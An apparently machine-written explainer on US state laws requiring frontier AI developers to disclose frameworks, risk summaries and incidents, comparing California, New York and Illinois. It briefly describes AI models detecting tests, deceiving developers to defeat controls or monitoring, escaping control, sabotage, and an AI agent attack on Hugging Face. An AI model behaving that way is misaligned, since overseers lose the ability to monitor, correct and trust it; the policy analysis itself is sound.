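# Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI model properties to state regulators and its effect on developers

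## What a duty to disclose is and how it could change behaviour

A mandatory disclosure law requires a company to tell a public authority, or the public at large, what it knows about the dangers of its product, but leaves the company free to make and sell that product. Governments have long used such laws for chemicals and consumer goods, and California, New York and Illinois have now passed them for the developers of the most capable AI models. Such a law could change a developer's behaviour even though the developer may still build and release its model. A company that has to publish an unflattering number might improve the number first, or might decide not to measure it.

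### Frontier models, hazard and risk

The state laws apply to frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California's September 2025 law, SB 53, identifies them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

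A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which makes it a convenient legal trigger, but it is a poor guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine learning marks 10^26 operations as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. Supporters of that threshold mostly defended it as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. One counterexample in the paper is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models in its family reason before they answer and do better on many tasks with more time to think, and a count of training operations leaves out that extra computation.

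Someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, and such a test is called a capability evaluation. An evaluator might set the model to break into a practice computer network, or ask it questions that professional virologists find hard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group wrote at the request of California's governor, says that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. It also warns that evaluation methods were immature and lacked common standards, and that models can often tell when they are being tested. A model may therefore score low because it is harmless or because the test is weak.

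Evaluations mostly measure hazard, the capacity to cause harm. Risk combines that capacity with how likely and how severe the harm is in use. Bommasani and colleagues contrast the safety of a knife with the safety of a knife on a playground, where the hazard is the same but the risk is greater. The risk from an AI model that can write working attack code depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place, and how much it adds to what attackers could already do with a search engine. A developer can measure and report the hazard, at least roughly, but it may not know the risk. This is especially true if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run a copy without the developer's knowledge.

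### Four choices in writing the law

Two disclosure laws can differ greatly. Suppose a company makes an industrial solvent and a legislature wants to know more about it.

The legislature must decide what the company has to disclose. It could ask for the solvent's composition, the results of toxicity studies, the plan for containing a spill, or a report of each spill that happens. For an AI developer, the equivalents are model properties such as training compute, evaluation results, a plan for managing dangerous capabilities, and incidents. The company writes its own plan and can make it a modest one, but it is harder to define a spill so narrowly that there is nothing to report. Before the state laws, developers disclosed least about what happened after release. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers' public disclosures scored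 an average of 47% for risks, 31% for the measures taken against them, and 15% for the models' downstream effects.

A disclosure duty also specifies who receives the information. The solvent maker might have to print a warning on the drum, or file an inventory with the fire department that nobody else may read. The inventory helps firefighters, but it can't help customers avoid the solvent, because they never see it. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards public disclosure because, they argue, journalists, academics and civil society groups often spot technological harms before governments do. They would let developers give sensitive commercial information to the government alone, and would have anyone who finds a specific vulnerability warn the affected companies before publishing it. Warning companies first makes sense, since a detailed public account of how to defeat a model's safeguards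 would also show others how to do it.

A disclosure law must also set when reports are due. It could require the solvent maker to give notice before it mixes its first batch, while only its own workers handle the solvent, when the product goes on sale, or after someone gets hurt. Staged disclosure requires more information as the product advances. For AI, the corresponding moments are before training, during internal use, at release and after harm, and the choice among them limits what a report can contain. A developer can estimate compute before training, but can evaluate a model only once it exists, and learns about effects on the public only after release. A duty to report before training can therefore cover little beyond intentions and compute. A duty that begins at release misses problems that arise while only the developer's staff are using the model. Bommasani and colleagues note that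 biosecurity rules govern research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it.

Finally, a law may go beyond disclosure by requiring tests or restricting use. A solvent maker that has never studied whether its product causes cancer can truthfully report that it has no data. A duty to test would make it run the study. A use restriction could keep the solvent out of household cleaners, whatever the label said. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) proposed both kinds of rule. A developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or even used it internally except to train and evaluate it. The bill let the developer choose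 the tests, so the duty was looser than a requirement to run a fixed list of studies. A law that only requires a company to report what it knows does not make it test or restrict use, and gives it some reason not to investigate risks.

### How disclosure could work without a ban

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critical commentary on SB 53 from Stanford Law School, describes the usual theory of how disclosure changes behaviour. Under this theory, once the facts are public, customers and investors abandon bad actors, shareholders press for reform, and companies behave better to protect their reputations. The commentary argues that this is inadequate for AI, and points to the 2008 financial crash, continuing environmental damage and the obesity epidemic, all of which happened despite disclosure rules. Those examples show that disclosure failed to prevent some bad outcomes, but not whether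 the outcomes would have been worse without it. A better test is to ask who would act on the information and what they would do.

Customers are the most obvious people to act on a disclosure. A workshop owner who reads that a solvent damages the liver has good reason to switch, because he breathes the vapour himself. Bommasani and colleagues hope for something similar in AI, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety practices that outsiders have verified. This is plausible where the buyer bears the harm, as when a bank worries that a model will leak its data. But customer pressure looks weakest for the catastrophes that California's law addresses, because the victims would mostly be people who had no part in the sale. A firm that buys a model to write software gains almost nothing if the model can't help a bioterrorist.

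Investors and courts are better placed, because lawsuits can make a company pay for the harm it causes. The 1998 settlement between American tobacco companies and state attorneys general required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. A company that has reported a hazard will struggle to persuade a jury that it didn't know about it. Disclosure also shows what competitors do. Under SB 1047, one relevant factor in judging whether a developer took reasonable care would have been whether its safety protocol was worse than those of developers of comparable models. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that careful companies could reduce their legal exposure by publishing their practices and having them verified. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay.

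Staff and journalists can compare what a company publishes with what it does. At the solvent plant, the shift worker knows that the spill plan has never been put into practice. A disclosure law can also change that worker's legal position. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of violations of law, so an employee of an AI company who reported that a model had been released in breach of the company's own safety policy might have had no protection. If a statute requires the company to follow its published policy, as California's now does for large developers, the same breach becomes unlawful.

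Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks are. Legislators can also use the reports later as evidence for a stricter law. A company that expects this may take more care in advance, but it may also try to make its reports unremarkable.

Finally, a duty to disclose can change behaviour even if no outsider reads the disclosure, because managers may learn something from preparing it. A solvent maker that has to add up its emissions may discover how much of the solvent it paid for is evaporating, and fix the leak to save money. Bommasani and colleagues expect AI incident reporting to work partly in this way, because writing up a problem may lead a company to deal with it before it becomes a system-wide failure or a lawsuit. This only works if the managers didn't already know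 about the problem. Cigarette companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. Making those managers measure the hazard again would have achieved nothing, though letting outsiders see the results might have achieved a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Still, the leading developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, so their managers are unlikely to learn much from a disclosure law unless it makes them measure something new.

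### What is built, what is tested and what is reported

Suppose a disclosure law passes and the solvent maker's reported emissions fall the following year. The air is cleaner only if the company changed its process. It may instead have put proper meters on its vents for the first time and learned that its old estimates were too high, or found a way to fill in the form that makes its emissions look lower.

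Evidence about AI needs the same separation between what a developer builds, what it tests and what it reports, because one can change without the others. Building includes the capabilities a developer trains into a model, the safeguards it adds, and its decision to release the model or hold it back. Testing covers which evaluations it runs, how hard it tries to draw out dangerous behaviour, and whether it lets outsiders try. Reporting covers whatever reaches the state or the public. Legislators recorded in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. If a developer was already running the tests, the law might produce a new document without adding to what is known.

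Reporting is the easiest of these outcomes to observe, but it is weak evidence of the other two, new testing and changes in what developers build. Reported incidents could rise because there are more accidents or because developers report them more honestly. A low count could reflect poor compliance, which Bommasani and colleagues say there is evidence of even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They also cite an earlier New York policy on AI that let each company decide whether it was covered, which led to "widespread null compliance". New testing is stronger evidence that a law has had an effect, and it can matter even when the product stays the same, because later regulators will need the results. Timing alone is weak evidence that a law changed what developers build. A developer may add a safeguard because a law made it report on the subject, but also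 because a customer asked for it or because its last model alarmed its staff.

### Why California chose disclosure

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Besides the duty to test and the limit on release, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

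Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. None of this is an argument for disclosure in particular. The objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which keeps the 10^26 threshold.

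The argument for disclosure came from the working group that Newsom convened after the veto, which produced the California Report in June 2025. The California Report addressed an "evidence dilemma" described by an international panel of experts, in which governments may impose useless rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait for proof. Disclosure is attractive in this situation because it generates some of the missing evidence. The report's principle was "trust but verify", which meant relying on developers' superior knowledge of their own models while giving outsiders the means to check their claims. The group endorsed no particular bill. Scott Singer, one of the lead writers, told TIME that the report avoided SB 1047's more divisive provisions, such as the shutdown requirement.

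SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to put the report into law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom, when he signed it, presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes a "very light-touch approach" and lists the amendments that met opponents' concerns. One amendment removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have provided much of the verification.

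## California's SB 53: what is reported, when and to whom

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, classifies companies by computing power and revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it never finishes or releases the model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Legislators raised that threshold from $100 million while amending the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a frontier model and still fall outside the large category.

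| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | In place throughout, with a review at least once a year | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | At or before release | The public, with redactions |
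| Summaries of risk assessments, inside the transparency report | Large frontier developers | At or before release | The public, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass it to other officials |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

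### One model from training to release

Under SB 53, a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue doesn't have to tell the state when it starts training a frontier model, and it never has to report how much computing power it used. It does have to publish a frontier AI framework, because the law requires one from every large frontier developer and gives new ones no grace period.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Four concern dangerous capabilities: the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk and how the company tests for them, the safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside evaluators. Five others cover how the company draws on national and international standards, protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to critical safety incidents,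 makes sure its staff carry out the framework, and decides when to update it. The tenth is risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

The company chooses its own approach to each subject. The committee told legislators that the bill prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A framework that describes occasional use of outside evaluators would apparently satisfy the statute, as would one that gives them access to every model.

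Heron finishes training in June, and the company's engineers start using it to write code and run experiments. Every three months, the company must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from this internal use, unless it writes to Cal OES to set another reasonable schedule. The statute does not define "reasonable" or provide for Cal OES to reject the schedule. It also does not specify how many assessments the company must make or how thorough they must be. The company would struggle to justify making none, since its framework has to describe how it assesses risk from internal use, but it could make a cursory one and summarise it accurately.

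The public never sees these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public. If the company kept Heron in-house for two years, it would not have to publish a report on the model during that time, however capable the model was.

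In August the company gives Heron to an outside laboratory for testing. This still doesn't trigger a public report, because the statute's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Releasing Heron to customers in October does count as deployment, so the company must publish a transparency report before or at the same time. If the company publishes the report at the moment of release, outsiders will have no time to read it before people start using Heron.

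Every frontier developer's report must contain the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A customer could find most of this on a product page. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, which leading developers were already publishing with new models. A start-up below the revenue threshold does not have to disclose whether it tested its model for danger, even if the model is as capable as Heron.

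A company may redact its framework or transparency report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not give the public or Cal OES a right to see the unredacted version.

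### The year after release

The company's duties continue after Heron is released. If its engineers retrain the model in March to make it better at chemistry, the company may have to issue a second transparency report, because the requirement covers substantially modified models as well as new ones. The company's framework must explain how it decides that a change is substantial, so the company has considerable control over how often it reports.

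The company must review the framework at least once a year but doesn't have to change it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Its engineers are still using Heron, so on the default schedule Cal OES would have received about five summaries of risk from internal use by the first anniversary of Heron's release.

Incidents have no schedule. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of these four events:

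1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out of the company, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

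The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this further. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The statute excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

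Legislators narrowed SB 53 so that some categories cover only incidents that actually cause harm. If thieves copied Heron's weights and nobody got hurt, the company would owe no report, although the thieves could then run the model without its safeguards. If Heron broke into another firm's servers during a test and exposed customer records, the company would probably owe no report either, unless the model deceived the company in the process. Newsom has since asked for proposals to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include cases like the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

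Deception is the only event on the list that can be reportable even if no one was harmed, which makes it the most useful for early warning. It also depends most on the developer, which has to catch the model deceiving its overseers and then judge that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report than a company with good monitoring and the same model.

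Cal OES's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The statute doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or say what it has fixed. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be a police force or a public safety agency, and need not be Cal OES.

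### A binding plan that the developer writes

The company could take every step above without anyone's permission. No official approves Heron before release, and it doesn't have to reach a set score on any test. As Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, current law sets no substantive standard for a frontier model before it goes on sale.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a company's framework promises that any model able to help a novice make a pathogen will have a filter on biology questions. If the company releases such a model without the filter, it breaks state law. If the framework said only that the company would "consider appropriate safeguards", the same release would probably be lawful. A cautious company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than a company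 that makes vague ones.

The company can also weaken its promises. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a revised framework, and the 30 days allowed for publication seem to let a company work under the new version before outsiders have read it. But the company must publish a justification for the change, which staff, journalists and rivals can compare with the old text.

SB 53 also prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither prohibition is limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so on a plain reading a blog post or an executive's interview could also break the law. The statute excuses statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

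Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations that continue for weeks. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that the attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but doesn't specify whether the case rests on SB 53.

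### Protection for employees who speak up

The state has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on people inside the companies to report problems. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

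An employee who sues is in a fairly strong legal position. She need only show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a much smaller group than everyone who works on a model. At Heron's developer, that would include the person who runs the bioweapon evaluations, but probably not an engineer who trains the model and notices something alarming. Contractors are also excluded, because legislators removed them from the bill. California's general whistleblower law would still cover the engineer for reporting that the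 company has violated SB 53. But SB 53 contains few rules about how dangerous a model may be, so the engineer could see a serious hazard and have no violation to report.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any director whom the employee has accused. This may change behaviour more than the fines do, because the people who run the company will hear about their staff's concerns.

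### Cal OES in 2026

Cal OES leads the state's response to major emergencies and had not regulated software companies before. Developers and members of the public send it reports through a confidential portal on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The portal accepts incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

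Michael Chen became the first AI science adviser at Cal OES in June 2026, five months after the reporting duties began (CCST, 2026). He works for the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that places scientists in state agencies, and reports to the commander of the cybersecurity centre. His brief includes critical safety incidents and the risks of internal use. He previously worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, where he advised developers on their risk frameworks and helped review one developer's report on sabotage by its own AI.

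Chen is well qualified, and reading the documents should be manageable. If six large developers filed every three months, he would have 24 summaries a year. Judging whether a summary is right is much harder. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment, test the model or question the staff who ran the evaluations. Cal OES may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but the statute has no matching provision for the summaries of internal risk. An official who read an alarming summary would have no obvious next step under SB 53 except to ask the company about it.

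Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report containing anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report on disclosures by covered employees. Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers that even the type of incident could identify the company. If Cal OES removes enough detail to prevent that, lawmakers may learn how many incidents occurred but not much about their causes.

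Cal OES can designate a federal reporting scheme as a substitute for California's if the federal requirements are at least as strict. A developer that opted for the federal scheme and then broke its rules would violate SB 53. As of September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report by thirteen writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest look at how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It is a sympathetic assessment, since its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also one of the lead writers of the California Report. Chen contributed before he joined Cal OES, and another of the writers now works at Anthropic. The report identifies three decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years: which companies the rules should cover,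 how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could check. A second CCST adviser, Justin Norman, is working on this at the department. The level of detail in companies' statements matters because companies have a duty to comply with them. If officials accept general statements, the attorney general will have little to enforce, but pressing for precision could lead companies to promise less.

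The Carnegie paper also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It describes SB 53's approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. That description is generous, because officials mostly receive summaries under the law.

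### Verification and the case for a narrow law

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". The law's text does lack a systematic way to verify compliance. The ban on false statements gives companies a reason to be honest, but it works only if someone can find out that a statement was false, and the people best placed to do so work for the company.

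Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 could help California get developers' reports checked independently. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so a company that expects a bad result can decline. Companies do have some reason to volunteer, because an audit can help limit their liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Mandatory independent testing was among the recommendations that Newsom released in November, but it is not yet law, according to Random Lengths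 News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Supporters of SB 53 see its limited requirements as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiment, so that legislators can base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This argument has some merit, because a test that the state wrote into law in 2025 might have been obsolete a year later, whereas a company can revise its framework as soon as it learns of a better method.

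But the state can't adapt as quickly as the companies can. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general use regulations to change which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, so changing the definitions requires a new law. The defence also depends on disclosure showing legislators which risks are real. SB 53 doesn't require reports of thefts and escapes in which nobody gets hurt, though a legislature would want to study these near misses before someone is hurt. Newsom ordered his review in September 2026 after incidents that were already public, so it offers little evidence that the confidential reports had alerted the state to anything new.

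## New York, Illinois and the legal limits on state disclosure laws

New York has given its regulator some of the flexibility that California's legislators withheld. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The first version of the bill required developers to use outside evaluators, but that requirement was dropped after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment that produced the final law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

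The amendment repealed and replaced the 2025 text. The final wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats almost exactly California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. It also requires developers to publish a frontier AI framework and transparency reports, as California does. The company that built Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, could probably publish the same documents for both states. The two laws differ mainly in what the company must tell officials directly and what officials can do next.

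### Registration in New York

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The rule applies wherever the company is based, as long as the model operates at least partly in the state. Accredited New York colleges are exempt when they do academic research.

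The disclosure statement must give the company's name and any other names it trades under, its main address, its New York offices and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information materially changes.

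Nothing on this list describes a model. The regulator can ask for more in the statement, but the statute doesn't require Heron's developer to include the model's training compute, test results or safeguards. From registration, the state mainly learns which companies accept that the law covers them. California has no list of these companies, so if Cal OES hears nothing from a company, it can't easily tell whether the company has nothing to report, thinks it is exempt or is ignoring the law. New York will publish the names of the companies that have filed, so a journalist can ask why one is missing. This should make it harder for companies to quietly decide they aren't covered, as many did under the earlier New York policy on AI.

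A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes towards the regulator's costs. Over a year the penalty comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue even for the smallest company in the large category. Officials can't reject a complete statement because they think the model is dangerous, so the ban on operating without a statement is only a little like a licensing system.

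The statements go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul named deputy director for the RAISE Act in September 2026. The registration portal opened in November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could provide expertise that a financial regulator lacks, though the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models.

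### Faster reports and wider powers

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a developer could delay the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for warning of imminent death or serious injury.

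New York's three-day reporting deadline is often too short for a company to find out why an incident happened, so the first report may contain little information, and the company doesn't have to amend it later. New York also kept California's narrow definition of an incident, so a company doesn't have to report a theft of model weights unless someone is hurt as a result.

Large developers must also send DIGIT the same summaries of risk from internal use that California requires. The default is again every three months, but DIGIT must agree to any other schedule. DIGIT can share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. This gives officials a way to refer an alarming summary, which California's statute doesn't provide.

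DIGIT can also write rules, and the statute lets it consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. DIGIT could therefore require companies to explain what caused an incident and what they fixed, without waiting for the legislature. However, this power covers information and does not clearly authorize DIGIT to set a safety standard for the models.

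New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and not following the company's own framework. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. CSIS notes that the act has no whistleblower protections, so the unit may get less help from company insiders than its California counterpart.

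### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. It was the third state law of this kind and the first to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

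The rest of SB 315 closely follows the other two laws. Large developers must publish a framework and regularly send the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, IEMA-OHS, summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law protects whistleblowers and sets up confidential channels for employees' concerns.

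SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay to the framework makes little difference to a company that must already publish one in California. The audit is new, and nobody will know how well it works until at least 2028.

If Heron's framework promises that a filter on biology questions will be in place before release, an auditor could check when the engineers switched it on and whether it worked on the version that customers received. In California, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer on both points. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, mentions requirements for access and for reporting, retaining and publishing audit results, so some of the auditor's findings should reach people outside the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next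 phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

This improves on self-reporting, but the audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. If the developer commits in Heron's framework only to "consider" a filter, it can pass by discussing one, so the audit gives it another reason to keep its promises vague. The developer also hires the auditor, who may worry about losing the contract after a harsh report. If Heron comes out in October and the audit takes place the following summer, the developer may already have released Heron's successor.

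Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside checks, while Massachusetts' S. 2630 would only require developers to disclose whether they used them. The Michigan bill was not close to passing when CSIS compared the bills in mid-2026.

Utah's failed HB 286 differed in covering everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that has a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Customer pressure might work better here than it does for bioweapons, since parents have an obvious reason to read such a plan. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

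The table compares the three laws that passed.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model past 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, and large developers must also register | Incident reports from frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | IEMA-OHS, and the attorney general for incidents |
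| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| Verification | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit, but a state-backed centre will help review frameworks | Yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one | Civil penalties, with a separate figure for subsequent violations |

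Developers will probably treat the strictest parts of the three laws as national rules. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, because the companies will deploy their models in all three states. A company that has to prepare an incident report for New York within three days gains little by waiting another 12 days to send it to California.

### Federal attempts to override the states

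Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and it has come close to doing so for AI more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

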